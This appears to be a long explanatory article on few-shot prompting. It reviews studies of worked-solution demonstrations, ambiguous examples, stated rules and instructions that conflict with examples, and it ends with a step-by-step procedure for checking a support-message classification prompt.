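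The second test does involve worked solutions. ProverQA gives a set of facts and asks whether a statement is true, false or uncertain. The edited demonstrations contain extra, distracting facts in a shuffled order, but the reasoning and the answer stay the same. These are results from the hardest level, with eight demonstrations:

| Model | No examples | Ordinary | All edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.0% | 57.8% | 51.9% |
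| Llama 3.1 70B | 58.3% | 75.0% | 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 56.5% | 74.5% | 67.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 73.3% | 71.5% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 82.0% | 87.1% | 86.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.3% | 85.9% | 84.6% |

On ProverQA, the largest loss from full editing was 6.9 points, in Qwen2.5 14B. (The paper reports this as 9.3%, relative to the score with ordinary examples.) Even so, models scored higher with the edited examples than with no examples in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and difficulty level. These gains are an exception to the finding that recent models no longer benefit from worked solutions.

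Some of that gain may again come from layout. The prompt asks for the reasoning and answer in JSON, a structured format. If the scoring software can't read the output, it takes the first character that looks like an option letter as the answer. Examples that show the layout could therefore raise the score without improving the model's reasoning.

On maths word problems, the edit adds irrelevant numbers, such as the weight of some marbles when the question asks how many there are. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* tested only Llama 2 models here. On the harder problems, the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 50.5% to 28.2% with 16 edited demonstrations, although each solution showed how to leave out the irrelevant numbers. The 13- and 70-billion-parameter models did no worse there than before, but the largest model lost 6.4 points on the simpler problems.

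### From 16 examples to 128

The losses might disappear with many more examples. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, gave models up to 128 worked solutions to problems from MATH and to questions about detective novels. More examples often made ordinary instruction-tuned models worse, including Llama 3.3 70B. Reasoning models, among them DeepSeek-R1, mostly improved. The figures for two reasoning models show how uneven the improvement was:

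| Model and task | 16 examples | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, geometry | 66.2% | 65.8% | 65.1% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3 14B, number theory | 86.7% | 88.0% | 86.3% | 90.9% |
| Qwen3 14B, detective novels | 76.0% | 74.0% | 70.8% | 72.7% |
| gpt-5.2, geometry | 76.0% | 74.7% | 75.4% | 75.8% |
| gpt-5.2, number theory | 89.6% | 91.1% | 88.6% | 91.5% |
| gpt-5.2, detective novels | 80.5% | 82.5% | 83.8% | 85.7% |

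These results don't contradict *From Harm to Help*, because they start at 16 examples and give no zero-shot score. Accuracy could drop with the first few examples and recover later. Lin and Lee's theory predicts this pattern when the examples at first suggest the wrong familiar task. It is still unclear whether 128 examples work better than none.

Chung and colleagues also tested whether the models learned from the solutions. They kept every geometry question and its final answer but replaced all the solutions with the one from the first example. With 16 examples, this made almost no difference. With 128, Qwen3 8B scored 1.3 points lower and Qwen3 14B scored 2.5 points lower. Chung and colleagues present this drop as direct evidence that models learn the procedures in the solutions.

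The losses are 6 and 12 of the 479 test problems, so they are only weak evidence. More notably, much of the gain from adding examples remained when every example had the same irrelevant solution. Going from 16 to 128 examples then raised the accuracy of Qwen3 8B by 8.1 points, compared with 9.4 points with the proper solutions. For Qwen3 14B, about half of the gain remained. Much of the benefit must therefore come from something other than matching each problem with its method.

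Models generally did better with their own solutions as examples than with the datasets' solutions. With 16 geometry examples, Llama 3.1 8B scored 23.6% with the dataset's solutions and 35.6% with its own, even though the researchers had selected only its solutions with wrong final answers. Qwen3 8B also did better with 128 of its own number theory solutions (88.5%) than with 128 by the stronger Qwen3 14B (81.2%). Chung and colleagues infer that examples need to be easy for the model to understand. Another explanation is that examples in a model's own style might help just because they interfere less with how it usually solves problems.

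On the reasoning tasks, demonstrations whose questions most resembled the test question did worse than the least similar ones, although similarity helped on a classification task with 77 kinds of banking request. For one reasoning problem, which required the altitude of a right triangle, the closest match used a shortcut for triangles with a 60° angle. *From Harm to Help* also chose the most similar problems, so its losses might have been smaller with a different selection.

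### Nothing new, or misleading detail?

These results could mean that worked examples contain nothing a strong model lacks, or that their surface details mislead it. Removing or garbling the examples should hardly change accuracy if they contain nothing new, whereas removing them should raise accuracy if their details mislead the model. In that second case, the most harmful examples should be those that closely resemble the question but use a different method.

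For ordinary instruction-tuned models on school and competition maths, the garbling tests favour the view that the examples add nothing new. The self-written solutions support it too, because a model's own failed attempts are unlikely to teach it mathematics it doesn't know. But a lack of new content can't explain why accuracy falls. The edited film reviews and the poor results with similar questions both suggest that misleading detail in the examples lowers it.

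The explanations combine when a model already knows how to solve a problem, because the example then offers little benefit to offset any harm from its details. The ProverQA gains suggest that the benefit can outweigh the harm when the model still has something to learn about the task or the required layout. Misleading detail is a less certain explanation for the losses in *From Harm to Help*, because long reasoning traces also lengthen the prompt. A control with equally long but unrelated traces would help separate the effect of misleading detail from the effect of length.

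The models tested are well behind those of late 2026. Most date from 2025 or earlier. The newer Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models have at most 31 billion parameters, and the Qwen3.5 models ran with their reasoning mode switched off. The most capable model tested, gpt-5.2, was a generation behind OpenAI's flagship by October 2026.

In the film-review test, editing all the demonstrations lowered Llama 2 70B's score from 100% to 87.6%, but the largest model of each newer family lost less than one point. The gpt-5.2 results suggest that the order of a short set of correct solutions can still affect a current model, even one that can solve most of the problems. Chung and colleagues represented each worked example as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together, and compared two orders of the same examples. One order made the path from point to point as smooth as possible, and the other forced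 sharp turns. With 16 geometry examples, gpt-5.2 scored 80.4% with the smooth order and 72.7% with the other. With 128 examples, the difference was only 0.6 points.

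## Specifying a task by example and checking what was understood

Someone who puts solved examples in a prompt usually has a particular rule in mind. The inputs, label set and format can indicate a familiar task, but two rules can share all three. Only the pairing of inputs with labels can distinguish such rules, and only if the rules give different labels for at least one of the example inputs.

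### Two rules that fit the same messages

Suppose a company wants to sort support messages into "urgent" and "not urgent", and an employee picks eight real messages as demonstrations. The four urgent ones happen to be about double charges and missing refunds, while the other four don't mention money. The examples fit the rule that a message is urgent if the customer needs a quick answer, but they fit the rule that a message is urgent if it mentions money equally well. Messages can combine the two properties in four ways:

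| | Mentions money | Doesn't mention money |
|---|---|---|
| Needs a quick answer | I was charged twice and my rent is due tonight. | I'm locked out and my presentation starts in ten minutes. |
| Can wait | Could I have a receipt for last month's payment at some point? | Do you plan to add a dark mode? |

All eight demonstrations resemble the message about rent or the one about dark mode, where the two rules agree. More messages of these kinds add no evidence favouring one rule over the other, because each label is equally probable under both. If a model starts at 99 to 1 in favour of the quick-answer rule because of what "urgent" normally means, the odds are still 99 to 1 after a thousand such messages.

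The rules give different labels to the locked-out message. If the prompt marks it "urgent", that label must be a mistake under the money rule. If labels follow the true rule 90% of the time, this one message multiplies the odds of the quick-answer rule over the money rule by nine.

Here the example and the ordinary meaning of "urgent" agree. The task is harder if the company wants the money rule, perhaps because "urgent" is its name for the billing team's queue. The prompt then needs examples that mark the locked-out message "not urgent" or the receipt request "urgent". If the odds start at 99 to 1 against the money rule, two such examples still leave the wrong rule slightly ahead, and a third raises the money rule's probability to 88%. If the labels were meaningless and the odds started even, one example would be enough to reach 90%. These numbers are invented, and the flipped-label experiments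 suggest that a real model may need many more examples, depending on its size and training.

A random selection of messages can easily miss the ones that distinguish between possible rules. If money and urgency go together in 95% of a company's messages, 16 randomly chosen examples contain no exception 44% of the time. Looking for an exception and including it is more reliable.

More examples help rule out accidental patterns. Suppose messages have 1,000 properties that are unrelated to urgency, each present in half of them. With eight examples, about eight of these properties will match the labels perfectly by chance, appearing in every urgent message and no others, or the reverse. With 20 examples, there will almost certainly be none.

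Many examples in ordinary language fit more than one task. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) uses the pair "let: let", which fits both copying a word and giving its past form, whereas "make: made" fits only the second task. 大学 means "university" in both Japanese and Chinese, so an example that translates "university" as 大学 doesn't show which language the user wants.

In *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) tested how ambiguous examples affect a small transformer, using arithmetic modulo 17, in which numbers start again at 0 after 16. The model was given pairs of numbers with their results and had to infer whether the rule was addition, subtraction or multiplication. The pair (0, 0) gives 0 under all three rules, so it doesn't help identify the rule, however often it appears. The average error was 6.3% with eight examples that distinguished the rules, and 4.8%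 with 64 examples of which about a quarter did.

Tong and colleagues also gave two Qwen models pairs such as a country and a sport, or a company and a person. One pool of examples was ambiguous, fitting several plausible rules, and the other pointed clearly to a single rule. With eight examples of countries and sports, the 235-billion-parameter model scored 60% with the clear pool and 20% with the ambiguous one. For companies and people, it scored 85% and 65%. The gap grew with more examples only for the sports, although Tong and colleagues say that it generally does. Each pool contained just ten pairs, so some of the difference may come from the particular countries and companies in it.

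### People and models on ambiguous tasks

Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022), in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, built a benchmark with the same structure as the support messages. AmbiBench has six tasks, in which a reader labels a sentence X or Y according to one feature. Every sentence also varies in a second feature that could explain the labels:

- whether the subject is a human or an animal, and whether the location is indoors or outdoors
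- whether a leader is religious or secular, and whether the pronoun is "he" or "she"
- whether the sentence has a proper noun, and whether it has a negation

In one experiment, the prompt contains two labelled sentences, such as one about a director in a museum and one about a hawk in a canyon. The reader then has to label a third sentence, about a hiker in a meadow. The hiker is human like the director but outdoors like the hawk, so the examples support either label. An informative instruction names the feature that determines the label, while an uninformative one replaces that name with "[category withheld]".

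With the uninformative instruction, people and many of the models scored about 50%, as they should. With the informative one, people made no mistakes on five of the six tasks, and OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 came close. The other models did poorly, including the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Each model answered 720 prompts per type of instruction, but the human scores come from only 51 people for one type and 33 for the other. Each person answered one prompt, so there were roughly five to nine people per task.

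The exception was negation, which people identified 100% of the time even without being told the feature. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that people find a "not" especially noticeable. A prompt writer with a strong default of this kind may not notice that the examples also fit another rule.

A second experiment replaced the helpful instruction with up to 20 examples, in which the two features varied independently. The chance that k examples leave both features possible is 2^(1−k), which is 12.5% after four examples and less than 1% after eight. The best model, text-davinci-002, did significantly better than the 96 human participants, whose accuracy was similar to that of a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters. All the models did considerably worse than an ideal learner that identifies the feature as soon as the examples allow it. The ideal learner has the advantage of knowing which features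 to consider, but a lack of evidence can't explain the models' later mistakes.

Because the labels are only X and Y, a model has to use the pairing of inputs with labels to succeed. But the features are all familiar, so AmbiBench tests whether a model can pick the right feature, not whether it can learn a new category.

Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on 272 ambiguous prompts from four of the tasks and tested it on the other two, where it improved greatly. It caught up with text-davinci-002 and appeared to beat it on the first eight examples. Fine-tuning on similar prompts in which only one feature varied gave no improvement. A model can therefore learn to look for the feature that the examples single out if its training includes cases where this matters.

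The paper also describes a more realistic test. A prompt asks for a command that creates online storage for a named person, and both of its examples have Japanese names and a Japanese storage region. The examples don't show whether the region is fixed or depends on the name. For new customers, text-davinci-002 sometimes chose another region, and did so far more often for white American names than for Indian or Greek ones. When the prompt included one more example, with a name of the new customer's national origin and the Japanese region, the model almost always chose the Japanese region for other names of that origin. The paper does not report whether an example with an American name had the same effect for Greek names.

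### Asking for the rule in words

An obvious check is to ask the model what rule the examples follow. Honovich, Shaham and colleagues (*Instruction Induction*, 2022) did this for 24 simple tasks, such as forming plurals, making a sentence formal and classifying film reviews. They told the model that a friend had received an instruction and five inputs and had written the outputs, then asked it to complete the sentence "The instruction was". They scored each stated rule by giving it to a model without any examples and measuring how well that model did the task.

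Rules written by InstructGPT scored 43.6 on average, compared with 66.4 for rules written by people. Rules written by the original GPT-3 scored 6.5, and often consisted only of "The friend's output was:". Even the human rules fell well short of a perfect score, so part of the shortfall comes from the model that carries out the rules. On most tasks, models could reach 80% or more by continuing from the five examples, so a model can often do a task better than it can describe it.

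AmbiBench gave a similar result. Tamkin and colleagues showed their two best models 20 examples, then asked them to name the withheld category. The models sometimes succeeded, especially with religious leaders and proper nouns, but they struggled on the other tasks despite labelling the sentences well.

A stated rule can also seem right but fail in some cases. For plurals, InstructGPT's rule was to add "s" to each word, which works for "cat" but not for "mouse". Honovich and colleagues recognise that examples can fit several rules. If "The coffee is too hot" becomes "The, too, hot", the rule could be to list the words that contain a T or the words with three letters. They found that five examples were usually enough to identify the rule in their tasks, but they did not design these tasks to have two competing rules.

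Their scoring measures whether the stated rule works, but not whether the model used that rule to label the inputs. For the support messages, a model's stated rule might be that urgent messages need a quick answer, since that is what the word means, yet the model might still label every refund request "urgent". Only its labels on messages like the receipt request would reveal the mismatch.

### When the examples contradict the instruction

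An instruction can clarify what the examples leave ambiguous, but it can also conflict with them. Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, tested such conflicts in 13 chat models. In each test, a user tells the model to do one thing in every reply, such as answering "USA" to every question. The conversation then contains 1 to 50 prepared replies in which the assistant does something else, such as answering "EU". The model then writes its own answer to a new question.

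In some of these tests, the instructed and the prepared replies were fixed phrases. In others they were varied texts, such as translations into Russian instead of French. The table shows how often a selection of models followed the instruction, averaged over conversation lengths, and the number of contrary replies at which the rate first dropped to 50% or less:

| Model | Fixed phrase: average | Replies to reach 50% | Varied text: average | Replies to reach 50% |
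|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | never, up to 50 | 70% | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 2 | 54% | 11 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
| Hermes-4 70B, no reasoning | 2% | 1 | 4% | 1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 | 32% | 6 |
| All 13 models | 27% | 7 | 43% | 12 |

The results for fixed phrases were not significantly related to scores on two standard benchmarks of general ability. Two models were run both with and without reasoning, and both did better with it. With fixed phrases, reasoning raised Hermes-4's average from 2% to 68% and GPT-5.2's to 64%. (The paper gives GPT-5.2's average without reasoning as 10% in one place and 17% in another.) Hermes-4 sometimes reached the right conclusion in its reasoning but still gave the prepared phrase.

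The content of the instruction also mattered. Claude Opus 4.6 followed fixed-phrase instructions 87% of the time when they matched its training, such as saying it loves being helpful, and 6% of the time when they went against it. The semantic prior has a similar effect on flipped labels, but here the prior concerns the model's values and factual knowledge.

Models probably held out longer with varied text because it gave them no single phrase to copy. In a follow-up with three models, Camassa and Shiller found that short labels such as "science" were followed about as poorly as fixed phrases, even though the model had to read the question to choose one. Varied sentences unrelated to the question did much better. This is a problem for classification prompts, whose answers are short and repetitive. The collapse that Liu saw after eight identical "cat" labels may have a similar cause.

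In these conversations, the prepared replies look like the assistant's own mistakes, so the model should go back to the instruction. But when a user writes a few-shot prompt badly, the examples that contradict the instruction may be right and the instruction wrong. A model can't know which one the user meant, so a high rate of following instructions isn't always desirable.

Even a single sentence can change how a model applies an instruction. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as another and then complete a sentence. For example, it had to read "letter" as "mouse" and complete "The cat chased the tiny gray". Across 870 ordered pairs of words, the instruction raised the average probability of the replacement word ("letter" in the example) from 0% to 59% and lowered that of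 the usual word ("mouse") from 18% to 2%.

They then put another sentence between the instruction and the question. The probabilities hardly changed after "The letter eats crumbs", which uses the new meaning, but after "The mouse eats crumbs" the model again gave "mouse" the higher probability. The same kind of sentence had little effect without the instruction, so repetition of a recent word probably doesn't explain the whole reversal.

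It is debatable whether the model disobeyed. An instruction to interpret "letter" as "mouse" doesn't forbid writing "mouse", and Goworek and Dubossarsky accept that their test measures which word the model produces, not how it understands the words. They also tested only one model. Still, the result shows that a sentence can work like an example even if it isn't labeled as one.

Models don't reliably point out such conflicts. *ConInstruct* (2025) tested models on prompts with contradictory instructions and found that they often didn't acknowledge the contradiction. Instructing them to ask for clarification worked, but it also made them ask when nothing was wrong.

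### A checking procedure

The tests in this and earlier sections can be combined to check a few-shot prompt. For the support messages, the steps are as follows.

1. Write down the intended rule and the most plausible alternatives. Besides money, urgent messages might be longer, angrier or more likely to come from one product's customers.
2. Collect ordinary test messages, on which the rules agree, and separating ones, on which the intended rule and an alternative disagree. Label them by hand. Use at least 20 separating messages for each alternative, with equal numbers of both labels. A model that guesses will get 15 or more of 20 right only about 2% of the time.
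3. Run the prompt with gold labels, and repeat it with the demonstrations in several orders.
4. Run it again with random labels, made by shuffling the gold labels among the demonstrations, and use several shuffles.
5. Replace the labels with symbols such as "foo" and "bar". Remove any other wording that reveals the task, and let "foo" mean urgent in half of the prompts and not urgent in the other half.
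6. In a separate run, ask for the rule in words. Give that rule to the model without demonstrations, and compare its answers on the separating messages with those from step 3, message by message.
7. Run a fully specified version of the prompt, with an explicit instruction and at least one separating example. If the model still fails, the examples may not have been the problem.

Step 7 follows a suggestion in *In-Context Learning for Robots*. Accuracy that stays flat as examples are added may mean that the model understood the task at once, that it makes little use of the examples, or that it can't do the task. Comparing an ambiguous task with a fully specified version helps distinguish these causes.

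*Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (Farajidizaji and Raina, 2026) offers a useful way to score the separating messages. The researchers gave Qwen3.5 models instructions that go against the usual task, such as choosing a wrong option in a multiple-choice test or reporting the opposite sentiment. They counted a usual answer as a failure only if the model also got that item right under the ordinary instruction, so that inability to do the task wasn't mistaken for obedience. A support team could likewise leave out messages whose urgency the model misjudges even when the instruction spells out the rule.

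### Reading the results

Three imaginary readers, like the idealised readers in the first section, show why the check needs both altered labels and messages that separate money from urgency. Each reader sees demonstrations in which the two always appear together, and otherwise makes no mistakes. Symbol answers are translated back into labels using the prompt's code, and an answer is counted as correct if it matches the quick-answer rule.

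| Reader | Gold labels, ordinary messages | Random labels, ordinary | Symbols, ordinary | Gold labels, separating messages | Symbols, separating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the word "urgent" and ignores the pairing | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Takes the money rule from the pairing | 100% | 50% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Takes the quick-answer rule from the pairing | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

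The money reader and the reader that takes the quick-answer rule from the pairing get the same scores on ordinary messages, so altering the labels isn't enough to reveal the misunderstanding. Separating messages with gold labels reveal it, but they can't show whether a correct answer came from the pairing or from the word "urgent". Finding that out requires running the separating messages with symbols too.

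Real results will be less tidy:

| Result | What it suggests | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| High accuracy with gold and random labels | The model can do the task from its prior knowledge | Whether it would follow the pairing if your rule were unusual |
| High accuracy with gold labels, much lower with random ones | The labels affect the answers | Which rule the model learned, or whether wrong labels merely confused it |
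| High accuracy with symbols on ordinary messages | The model used the pairing | Whether "foo" stands for urgent or for money |
| Low accuracy with symbols | The model failed to learn the code, or depends on the label words | That it would fail with ordinary labels |
| Separating messages follow the intended rule | The model prefers it to the alternative you tested | That no other alternative explains the answers |
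| Separating messages split about evenly | The model is guessing, or switches between the rules | Which of these is happening, without repeated runs or the probabilities |
| The stated rule is right but the answers don't follow it | The model can describe the rule without applying it | What it uses instead |
| The answers are right but the stated rule is wrong | The model may apply a rule it can't describe | That its answers will stay right on new kinds of message |

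A model's predictions of its own answers can't replace running the test. In Camassa and Shiller's experiments, models predicted whether they would follow the instruction or the prepared replies, and were right 83.5% of the time. But they followed fixed-phrase instructions only about 27% of the time, so always predicting that they wouldn't would have been right about 73% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would follow the instruction in 14% of cases but followed it in 93%.

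### An instruction, other labels or more examples

If the model gets the separating messages wrong and the rule is easy to state, an instruction is the first thing to try. In AmbiBench, one sentence naming the feature raised people's accuracy from chance to nearly perfect and helped the best models almost as much. Whether an instruction works also depends on the model's size. In Farajidizaji and Raina's multiple-choice tests, models were told to choose a wrong answer. The smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, still gave the correct answer on 71 to 96% of the questions it could solve, compared with under 5% for the 27-billion-parameter model. But on one set of arithmetic problems, the largest model ignored the instruction more often than the 9-billion-parameter model did.

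The examples have to agree with the instruction. An employee who adds "Mark a message urgent if the customer needs a quick answer" should check the old examples for messages labelled under a different rule. The results on contrary replies suggest that a few such examples can outweigh the instruction in some models.

Examples can also correct an instruction that the model misreads. Tong and colleagues mention the Indian English use of "revert" for "reply", which a model may take to mean "undo". In their theory, a single unfamiliar instruction adds a fixed penalty, while the evidence from consistent examples keeps growing. Unfamiliar wording that changes from one example to the next can add a new penalty each time, so using the same terms throughout is safer. The theory describes an idealised predictor, and a real model matches it only if it handles the unfamiliar wording similarly.

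Changing the labels makes sense when the rule differs from what the label words normally mean. A company that wants the money rule could call its labels "billing" and "other", which removes the conflict with "urgent" and still describes the rule. Neutral symbols also remove the conflict, and models usually handle them better than flipped labels. But symbols lack whatever help the label words provide, so for most prompts they are more useful as a test than as a permanent solution.

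More examples help when the rule is hard to put into words or when accidental patterns fit the few examples in a short prompt. They should include both urgent messages that don't mention money, such as the one from the locked-out customer, and non-urgent messages that do, such as the receipt request. If all the exceptions are of the first kind, the examples also fit the rule that a message is urgent if it mentions money or a deadline. The new examples should not all come at the end, because models tend to give later examples more weight, and a long run of one label can push a model towards giving the same answer every time. Worked solutions sometimes lower accuracy, so if the examples include written reasoning, it is worth testing the prompt without it too.
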